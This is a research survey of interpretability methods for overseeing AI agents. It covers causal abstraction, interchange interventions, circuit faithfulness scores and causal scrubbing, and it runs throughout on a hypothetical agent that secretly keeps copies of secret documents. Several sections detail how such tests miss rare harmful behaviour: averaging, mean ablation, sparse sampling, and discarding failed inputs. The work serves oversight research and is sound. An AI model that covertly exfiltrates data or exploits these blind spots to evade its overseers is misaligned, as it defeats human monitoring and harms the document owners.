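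The second row has five causal states, the same as the number of agent states, but they describe what the overseer has learned. None of them means "has a copy that nobody has found". An untested agent with a copy is in the same class as one without, so the copy is still a hidden harm. No predictive model could separate the two, because their histories are identical. The model does distinguish an untested agent from a cleared one, and it predicts that auditing an untested agent while its document is filed will raise the alarm half the time.

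With the unreliable audit, each audit a filed agent passes makes a copy less likely. The probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and so on. Each value gives a different forecast for the next audit, so no two of these histories can share a class. The smallest predictive model of a five-state agent therefore has infinitely many classes.

### Smaller models that nobody can run

The original five-state description is far smaller than that infinite model, but it is not predictive, because its states specify whether there is a copy, which the history may not reveal. Once we allow non-predictive models, bisimulation may stop before reaching the smallest one. It merges states that make identical predictions, but it can't remove a state whose predictions are a combination of other states' predictions. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for building the smallest ordinary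 model.

Models can shrink further if we allow negative probabilities. For example, a box shows two cards, each red or black, and then hides them. We may ask for the colour of the first card or the second, but not both. The box answers and then shows two new cards. An ordinary model needs four states, one for each pair of colours. But the predictions for "both black" equal those for "only the first is red" plus those for "only the second is red" minus those for "both red". We can therefore delete "both black" and represent it by giving those three states weights of 1, 1 and −1. The chance that the first card is red is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, as it should be when both cards are black.

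Rosas and colleagues show that with such weights, an efficient procedure can always reduce a finite model to the smallest possible size. The reduced model predicts every outcome perfectly, but nobody can run it as a simulation, because there is no way to pick a state with probability −1. It also can't be read as a description of what is inside the system, so it explains almost nothing.

They conclude that no world model is best for everything, and recommend choosing one by its use. Models with negative weights need the least memory, and the ε-transducer shows what an agent could learn. For investigating a bad outcome, they suggest reasoning backwards from later events to earlier states. After an alarm, the overseer would learn this way that the filing agent had a copy from the start, whereas the causal state "alarm" only forecasts more alarms. So even with the interface fixed, the choice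 of model depends on its purpose.

### Learning the variables from a network

In causal abstraction, an expert usually supplies the simple model of a detailed system. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn it from measurements of the detailed system alone. They assume that the detailed variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor combines signals from some neurons and passes the result to others. They prove that the causal model connecting the factors is then a uniform transformation of the detailed one, in Beckers and Halpern's sense.

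The factors are still not unique, because we could split one into two without changing any neuron's behaviour. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has anchors: at least one neuron that feeds into only that factor, and at least one that receives input from only that factor. We can read a factor's connections from those of its anchors, so the wiring is unique apart from the numbering of the factors. This is less strict than constructive abstraction, which assigns each neuron to at most one cluster, because neurons that are not anchors may contribute to several factors.

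The factors' values are harder to determine. The model fits equally well if we relabel them in any way that loses no information. If each factor is a linear function of its inputs, only its scale and zero point remain arbitrary. In simulations where at least one side of the mechanism was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When both sides were non-linear, the average fell to 0.63.

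Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. Each network had 96 hidden neurons, which the method had to summarise with three factors. The researchers compared the learned factors with divisibility by 2 and by 3, the obvious concepts for solving the problem, and with irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7. On a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, the average score was 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the irrelevant ones.

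One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was much weaker, with a dependence score of 0.32. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the network uses a different method, perhaps a shortcut that works only up to a million. They have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the network's answers as the model predicts.

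The method found relevant structure without anyone specifying what to look for, but people still made important choices. The theory assumes that they know the right number of factors, and in the arithmetic test they also supplied the concepts used to interpret the factors. The method could miss a secret copy if every neuron that represents it also has other functions, because the copy's factor then has no anchor. It could also miss the copy if copies are rare, because a model with only a few factors may fit the recordings well without including one for the copy.

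### What the observer still has to choose

An overseer who logs traffic and computes the causal states will put filing agents with a copy in different classes from those without one, even if the overseer has never thought about copies. This is an advantage over starting from a reward or a question. The overseer still has to choose what to record and which actions to try, but recording everything that leaves a machine is easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

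Wentworth accepts that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense, but expects any generally intelligent observer to be able to learn whichever ones it needs, much as people can build a thermal camera to detect infrared light they cannot see. The difficulty for an overseer is knowing that they need such a tool. An overseer who sees only the labels "working" and "filed" has a model that predicts them perfectly, and so has no reason to start logging traffic.

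Recording more also makes the model larger. Random noise adds no causal states, because it does not help to predict anything, but every lasting feature that shows up in the log adds some. If a filing agent has twenty harmless yes-or-no settings that can vary independently and all affect the log, there are over a million combinations, before counting the copy. The causal states then separate agents by whether they have a copy, but also by each of the twenty settings, and nothing in the mathematics marks the copy as the important one. To make the model small enough for people to read, somebody has to decide which of the twenty-one distinctions to keep.

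## Whether the map from network to explanation must be restricted

In causal abstraction, an explanation cannot distinguish patterns of activity that the alignment map assigns to the same value, so the map determines the classes. Distributed alignment search starts with a finished algorithm and then fits the map to it. The explainer therefore sets the classes after choosing the explanation, and a more flexible map makes it easier to find classes that make the explanation fit.

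Decoding a telegram carries the same risk. You can decode it into any message of the same length if you may pick a new rule for each character after deciding what the telegram should mean. But if you must shift every character along the alphabet by the same amount, there are only 25 possible readings, so a reading that makes sense is good evidence of what the sender wrote.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on hierarchical equality. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two answers. Another circuit checks the left pair and, separately, works out the final answer from all four shapes. It never checks the right pair by itself. But its two results agree exactly when the right pair matches, so if we define "the right pair matches" as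 "the two results agree", the circuit implements the obvious algorithm perfectly. The interventions become strange, though, because to set the left answer to "match", we have to hold the first result at "match" and also rewire the second so that it depends only on the right pair.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map almost always exists if nothing limits its complexity. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as tested by interchange interventions. The theorem needs five assumptions:

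| Assumption | Grounds for it |
| --- | --- |
| We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | This is true of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activity in every layer | It holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random |
| From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output | It can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
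| The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network solves the task | Otherwise its outputs would not match the algorithm's |

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since we can number the inputs, we can also number the activity patterns they produce in a layer. A single real coordinate can hold any of these numbers, so the map can store a pattern's full number in every new coordinate. The coordinate that stands for "the left pair matches" then identifies the entire input, so we can use it to look up the variable's value.

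Suppose we copy one coordinate from a source input. That coordinate carries the source's label, and the others still carry the base's. No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which network activity it corresponds to. We choose activity that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer for the mixture. Such activity exists by the third assumption. Small enough changes to it leave the answer the same, so there are enough suitable activity patterns to give each mixture a different one.

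The network then passes every test, but only because whoever built the map ran the algorithm on every mixture in advance. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

An overseer could wrongly conclude that the filing agent keeps copies of secret documents, or that it doesn't. Suppose an explanation of the agent includes a variable "will keep a copy", which is 1 whenever the document is marked secret and has no effect on the agent's messages. If two agents send the same messages and meet the theorem's assumptions, the explanation fits both of them with or without this variable, even if only one ever keeps a copy.

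### Untrained networks that pass the test

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest only selects which neurons stand for each variable. A linear map can first rotate the activity. A non-linear map passes the activity through a reversible neural network, which researchers can make more powerful by adding layers or neurons.

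They began with small networks (three layers of 16 neurons each) that had learned hierarchical equality almost perfectly. With linear maps, IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer. This drop looks like evidence about where the network stores the two answers, but it disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer.

Next they tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most powerful maps still achieved an IIA of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually caught up.

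In the second task, indirect object identification, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, IIA was 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size.

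The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. We therefore learn very little about a network from a single IIA score for a powerful map, but the simplest map that works seems to reflect what the network has learned.

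No map worked well for the algorithm that copies the first item in a hierarchical equality problem and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed at about 50 per cent. The network had kept the necessary information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activity, but the map was too weak to use it. The map could exceed 99 per cent on 1,000 training examples, but not 55 per cent on the full training set. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. For the more natural algorithms, however, the search succeeded even on networks that could not do the task.

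### Restricting the map to straight lines

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and one experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports it well because they knew the right answer. The input is three pairs of items, and the output is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks "left and middle" and "middle and right", and then asks whether either holds. The other checks the middle pair, checks whether either outer pair matches, and then asks whether both hold. The two always give the same output. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, and tested both algorithms on both networks:

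| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Left and middle", "middle and right" | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| "Left and middle", "middle and right" | Non-linear | About 100% | Almost as high |
| "Middle", "either outer pair" | Linear | About 100% | About 65% |
| "Middle", "either outer pair" | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

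The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could not distinguish the algorithms. But these networks had been trained to store each variable in its own set of neurons, which suits a linear map. A network without that training may not store variables this way.

Some networks store variables in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activity encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position, so a rotation cannot separate the positions. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow any map, we can find variables that it doesn't use. There is no established principle for choosing a restriction between these two extremes.

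It is unclear how often the first problem arises in practice. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, as a non-linear representation, but Geiger and colleagues count the same research as evidence of multidimensional linear features. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so this example does not show that linear maps are inadequate.

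Linear maps have a problem of their own, which researchers were already arguing about before the theorem. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which changing part of a network's activity has the expected effect, but through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A made-up network with three neurons shows how this can happen. The input x is 0 or 1:

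| Neuron | Normal activity | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | x | None |
| b | Always 0 | Adds 2b |
| c | x | Adds c |

Normally the output is x, and it depends on the input only through c. If we rotate a and b by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is proportional to a + b. Copying that coordinate from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = 0 makes both a and b 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as it would be if x were 1. Copying in the other direction changes the output from 1 to 0. The explanation "this coordinate stores x" therefore has an IIA of 100 per cent, even though copying the coordinate never changes c.

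Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions might be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. In the made-up network, the rotated coordinate controls the output but doesn't show how the network normally produces its answer. An overseer who wants to steer an agent could accept an explanation of this kind, but one who wants to know what the agent is doing needs an account of how the network normally works.

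Explanations can also fail to be unique. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. The three-neuron network is an example of the latter, since x fits both neuron c and the mixture of a and b. Requiring the map to be linear rules out the arbitrary maps in the theorem, but it still leaves more than one explanation.

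Another reply is to allow a map of any complexity but penalise its complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity, since a powerful enough classifier can learn the task itself. They proposed measuring how much a classifier could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, or choosing the classifier with the shortest description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never settled. Based on their own results, they lean towards linear maps for the language models, but admit they cannot justify this formally. A plot of IIA against complexity gives an overseer much more information than a single score, but somebody still has to decide how much extra complexity a better score is worth.

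### Explanations that predict new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They think a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because the map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

They also discuss what it takes for part of a system to represent something. The part must carry the relevant information, the system must use that information in the task, and the part must be able to get it wrong. The second condition isn't enough to rule out contrived maps. Geiger and colleagues think that even the circuit that never checks the right pair separately carries and uses the information that the obvious algorithm requires, if we allow the strange interventions.

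Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares two judgements of sameness, they should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. A child who can tell them apart but still fails must have learned something narrower. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

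Sutter and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this reply. In their main experiment on language models, the same names could appear in the training and test sentences. When they used different names in the two sets, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialised model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear map also did fairly well. The perfect scores on untrained models may therefore have depended on the overlap in names.

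Testing a map on new inputs of the same kind is not enough, however. The maps for hierarchical equality and for the three pairs were also tested on inputs not used in training, and they still gave high scores to untrained networks and to an algorithm that the network had not learned. The test has to change something that a contrived map would depend on, such as the names, and the researcher has to guess what that is. A failure to generalise can expose a bad map, but passing one such test does not prove that a map is good.

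### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (March 2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to avoid choosing the algorithm first. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

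To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither the variants nor the other network should be consistently closer. The resulting score, congruity, is near 1 when the comparison cannot distinguish the networks and near 0 when it always can.

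Sun and Toneva first wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate, so outputs alone would hardly have distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between those that sort and those that look for duplicates.

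They also compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

The method still restricts the map, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activity into the other's. It also depends on the choice of task. If a filing agent's secret copy has no effect on the task, the method may freely alter the components that store it. Two agents could then count as equivalent even though only one keeps a copy.

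### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind them. They borrow the idea from economics, where authors who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data support that conclusion and not another. For causal abstraction, one such assumption is that the search found a genuine alignment and did not reach a high IIA through optimisation alone.

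Under their protocol, authors should state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them (or say what evidence would count against it), and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section of this kind. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, three did so with caveats, and the other two studied how such scores can mislead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them all, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

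In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and also recorded no dedicated sections. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

Disclosure would tell a reader where to look for the false fits in this section, though it would not have prevented any of them. If a paper states that its map should work on names that were not used to fit it, anyone with access to the network can test this.

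### Changes that keep the explanation intact

Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, and an overseer would like an explanation of one to apply to the other. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out when it will. They assume that each variable of the explanation has its own block of coordinates. Under certain conditions, some training methods recover the right blocks but leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined, a property called block identifiability.

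They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it does no more than reversibly rewrite the values within each block and then move coordinates to new positions, as long as we keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to.

For example, suppose two switches, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and each is a block. In a new representation, the first coordinate records whether the switches differ and the second is x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means setting the first coordinate to whatever value the second has, rather than to a fixed value. The circuit from Geiger and colleagues has the same fault because it stores the left answer and a mixture of the left and right answers.

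This restriction differs from requiring linearity. It allows a nonlinear map that stays within a block, but rules out a linear map, such as a rotation, that mixes two blocks. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof mixes all the activity in a layer, so it is ruled out unless the whole layer is one block.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried moving interventions between small networks that compress and reconstruct artificial data. Of ten networks trained to receive the interventions, four reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, the transferred interventions had nearly the intended effects. Their errors were at most 1.2 per cent on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.8 per cent for ordinary reconstruction.

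The theorem settles which maps are safe for someone who already has the right blocks and a correct explanation. It does not help anyone find those blocks or that explanation, a task Zaghw and colleagues list among the main open problems. A permitted change also cannot recover a distinction that the explanation has dropped. Suppose the filing agent's whole state is one block, and the explanation records only whether the document is filed. An overseer who sets that variable to "filed" could put the agent in F0 or F1, and would need another rule to choose between them.

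## Whether outputs and averages are enough to test an explanation

Even when the map is safe, the explanation still needs testing, and most tests reduce thousands of comparisons to one number. That number is itself a coarse-graining, because many different outputs can get the same score on an input, and a small error on every input can produce the same average as a large error on a few. An explanation can therefore score close to 100 per cent and still be wrong about a harmful behaviour.

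### Two names out of fifty thousand words

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs indirect object identification. For example, the model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". They identified a circuit that seemed to be mostly responsible for this behaviour. To test it, they replaced the activity outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences and measured how strongly the model still preferred "Mary" to "John".

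Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the score. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a number, the logit, which is higher for more probable words. The score is

100% × [logit("Mary") − logit("John")] using only the circuit / [logit("Mary") − logit("John")] in the full model

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 per cent. At 100 per cent, it would prefer "Mary" exactly as strongly as the full model does.

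But the difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, and the score ignores all but two of them. In this made-up example, the circuit scores 100 per cent:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" ÷ "John" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 60% | 3% | 10% | 20 |
| Circuit only | 6% | 0.3% | 90% | 20 |

The full model usually writes "Mary", while the circuit nearly always writes "the". The score still suits someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names, but it is no use to an overseer worried about words other than those names.

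*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared outputs across the whole vocabulary using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they match. For this circuit it averaged 5.15. Assuming natural logarithms, the circuit typically gave the words the model favoured about 1/170 of the probability the model gave them. Part of the gap comes from a harsher test, which replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from sentences that could differ in place and object as well as names, whereas the original data changed only the names.

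### How to switch off the rest of the network

Researchers can remove whole components of a network or only the connections between them. They can replace the missing activity with zero, an average or activity from another sentence, either at every word or only at certain positions. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit could score above 100 per cent or below zero under different combinations of these choices, all of which seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by its connections and word positions, but the test that best matches this description gave a median well over 100 per cent. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored the equivalent of 348 per cent.

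The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. If we average first, the circuit scores 1.5 / 2.05, or 73 per cent. If we divide first, it scores 50 and 1,000 per cent, which average 525 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the scores were much higher, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

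The choice of replacement also determines what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activity with an average removes only what varies between the test sentences. The right answer is always a name, so the mechanism that makes the model produce a name can keep working outside the circuit. Replacing activity with zero switches that mechanism off, so the circuit must include it. Miller and colleagues think either choice can be right, depending on the question. They also tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on two tiny networks whose programs they knew. The methods seemed to make mistakes when they defined the correct circuit using zeros, but all three were perfect when the definition used activity from other inputs, as the methods did.

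If the filing agent secretly copies every document in the test set, the copying mechanism may behave the same way each time. Replacing its activity with the average then changes nothing, so an explanation can omit the mechanism without scoring lower.

### Three tests of what the parts do

Scores like these measure how well part of a network can perform a task without the rest, but not whether an explanation of what that part computes is right. *Causal scrubbing*, a method published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests this by replacing activity inside the network in ways that should have no effect if the explanation is true. For example, suppose that, according to the explanation, some neurons record only whether a number is greater than 3. We can then replace their activity on the input 5 with their activity on the input 8, and the model should perform as well as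 before. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements together, and also replaces the activity of any part that is irrelevant under the explanation. If one part feeds several others, the method first duplicates it, so that each route through the network can receive a different input. Causal scrubbing exposes some errors that the other tests miss, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

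Interchange interventions, the basis of IIA, also allow replacements that change the explanation's variables.

Jenner's locally consistent abstractions apply the condition for an exact quotient to one step of the computation at a time, so they need an explicit map from the network's activity to the explanation's variables.

| Test | What the tester compares | A bad explanation that can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
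| Causal scrubbing | The network's average performance before and after the replacements | "Every detail matters", which permits no replacements |
| Interchange interventions | The final outputs of the network and the explanation | One with invented steps that never affect the output |
| Locally consistent abstraction | The results of each single step | One that mentions only one of two identical mechanisms |

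Invented steps in an explanation could give an overseer false reassurance. Suppose the filing agent sends a message whenever it stores a document. An explainer claims that the agent checks whether it has permission to keep the document, then sends the message whatever the result. The explainer assigns this "permission check" to a few neurons that have no effect on the message. Changing the check then makes no difference to the explanation's output, and changing the neurons makes no difference to the network's, so the IIA is 100 per cent even though the agent may have no such check. Causal scrubbing can accept the explanation too, because it also tests only the final output. Unlike the false fits in the previous section, this one needs no elaborate map. The explanation would fail as a locally consistent abstraction unless the result of the check could be recovered from those neurons by some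 map.

Testing one step at a time has a different weakness. If a copying mechanism stays off on every test input, the local test can accept the claim that this part of the network always produces zero, because it tries each step only on activity those inputs produce. The other two tests combine activity from different inputs and run the rest of the network on the mixture, which may happen to switch the mechanism on.

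Tests of the final output can also be too strict. If a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation does the same calculations with 32-bit numbers, every step is almost exactly right. But the motion is chaotic, so the tiny differences grow until the two outputs no longer resemble each other. The explanation then has only a small error on the local test but fails the other two completely.

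Full causal abstraction compares every variable after every intervention, so it rejects both invented steps and missing duplicates. But such a strict test isn't always best. An overseer might want to detect unusual behaviour by noticing when an explanation of normal behaviour stops working. If the explanation has to include the agent's copying mechanism to pass the test, it will still work when the agent makes a copy, so the overseer won't notice the copying.

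### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing usually compares the model's average loss before and after the replacements, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a network adds up shopping bills but always makes the total £1 too high. The last item on each bill is equally likely to be a 50p charge or a 50p discount. An explanation claims, wrongly, that the network ignores the last item. To test it, we replace the last item with one from another bill:

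| Real last item | Replacement | How often | Error before | Error after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | The same | 50% | £1 | £1 | 0 |
| Charge | Discount | 25% | £1 | £0 | −£1 |
| Discount | Charge | 25% | £1 | £2 | +£1 |

The average error is £1 both before and after, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. Comparing the bills one at a time would show that half of the totals had changed. This happens only because the network's totals were wrong to begin with. If they had been correct, every change would have increased the error.

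One argument for comparing averages is that researchers often want to explain why a model performs well overall. Comparing individual outputs would also require them to explain noise, such as the arbitrary answers of an untrained network. Critics object that when only averages are compared, an explainer can dismiss a real mechanism as noise. This objection is serious for an overseer because a mechanism that makes a model slightly better on some inputs and much more dangerous on others might barely change its average loss.

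### One input in a thousand

IIA avoids this cancellation by comparing outputs one at a time, but it then averages the results, so a rare failure has little effect on the score. If the filing agent sends out a secret copy on one input in 1,000, the explanation "no copy is ever sent" is still right 99.9 per cent of the time, like the overseer in the first section who always answered "no copy".

A random test misses the copy with probability 0.999, so 500 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, the overseer needs about 3,000 tests:

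| How often the agent sends a copy | Chance that 500 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | About 3 million |

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed to encounter the input is three divided by the rate at which it occurs. A test that includes the input is still useless unless it records something that the copy affects.

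Reporting a high percentile instead of the average helps a little. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a tester needs 1,736 random tests to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the error, with 99 per cent confidence and a margin of half a percentage point. The tester needs 31,236 for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points. Even that limit allows an error of any size on the worst 1 in 1,000 inputs.

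They also looked for the worst cases directly, using a million combinations of test sentences and replacement sentences for each of three circuits:

| Circuit | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

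Many of the worst cases for indirect object identification involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace), possibly because parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Nobody designed these sentences to be difficult, and the data contained only eight objects, so other objects might give worse results. The circuit for predicting years did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

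Random tests also cover only the kinds of input the tester thought to include. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal activity by reducing its dimensions or by clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the original. The second kind of mismatch is more dangerous for an overseer, because the explanation then performs well on inputs where the real model does not.

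### Explanations that hold for some inputs

One response is to use different explanations for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the middle layers, the explanation "it has already added the first two numbers" fitted some inputs, while "it still holds the third number separately" fitted others. They therefore tested each explanation on pairs of inputs, swapping activity in both directions, and assigned it as many inputs as possible while keeping its IIA above a chosen threshold. They assigned the remaining inputs to a trivial explanation, which is only that the network gets from the question to the answer.

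They also tried a logic task with 64 possible inputs. With a threshold of 100 per cent, no single explanation covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of explanations covered 75 per cent and another covered 88 per cent. At 80 per cent, every explanation covered all the inputs, so the choice of threshold can make a large gap in an explanation disappear.

The trivial explanation always passes because it makes no claim about the steps in between. If the filing agent's copies fall under the trivial explanation, the overseer at least gets a list of unexplained inputs to investigate, provided those inputs were tested. Pîslar and colleagues could test every possible input, since one task had 1,000 and the other had 64, but nobody can test every document a filing agent might receive.

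Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the inputs that an explanation handles badly to improve it. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. At one place in the network, the explanation "this stores the final answer" had an IIA of about 78 per cent. It worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was just C. This suggested that "A and B" was a separate variable. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer on every input.

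A harder task was to find where Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, stores the language spoken in a city. The overall interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 14.3 per cent, but it was around 98 per cent within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier could use the model's activity to predict, with 90 per cent accuracy, which group a new city belonged to.

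This method could still miss a copy. Li and colleagues first discard every input on which the model gets the task wrong, so that they don't mistake bad performance for a bad explanation. If sending a copy counts as getting the task wrong, this step removes the harmful inputs before the analysis begins. Li and colleagues also accept a group of inputs as well explained if about 98 per cent of the pairs in it pass. Suppose one input in a group of 1,000 triggers a copy and fails when paired with any of the others. That makes 999 failures among 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent, so the harmful input can remain in the well-explained group.

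### Guarantees about an average

Researchers often stop testing when a score looks good, or run extra tests where they suspect a failure, and either habit can make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which give a range after each test. With a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, every one of those ranges contains the true average, so testers can stop at any time. They may also choose some interventions more often than originally planned, as long as they give those results proportionally less weight.

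Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each test swapped about a tenth of these neurons between two images, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When each test swapped about half of them, agreement fell to 69 per cent and no version could be certified. The guarantee therefore depends on which interventions the tester declares.

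It also depends on the score. For indirect object identification, Asiaee ran GPT-2 on an altered sentence, restored the original activity in part of the model, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. Certifying a recovery of at least 90 per cent took 102 tests for a circuit of 13 attention heads and 110 for a circuit of three. But this score counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100. It also compares only the two names, so the certificate does not cover the words that made the KL divergence so large.

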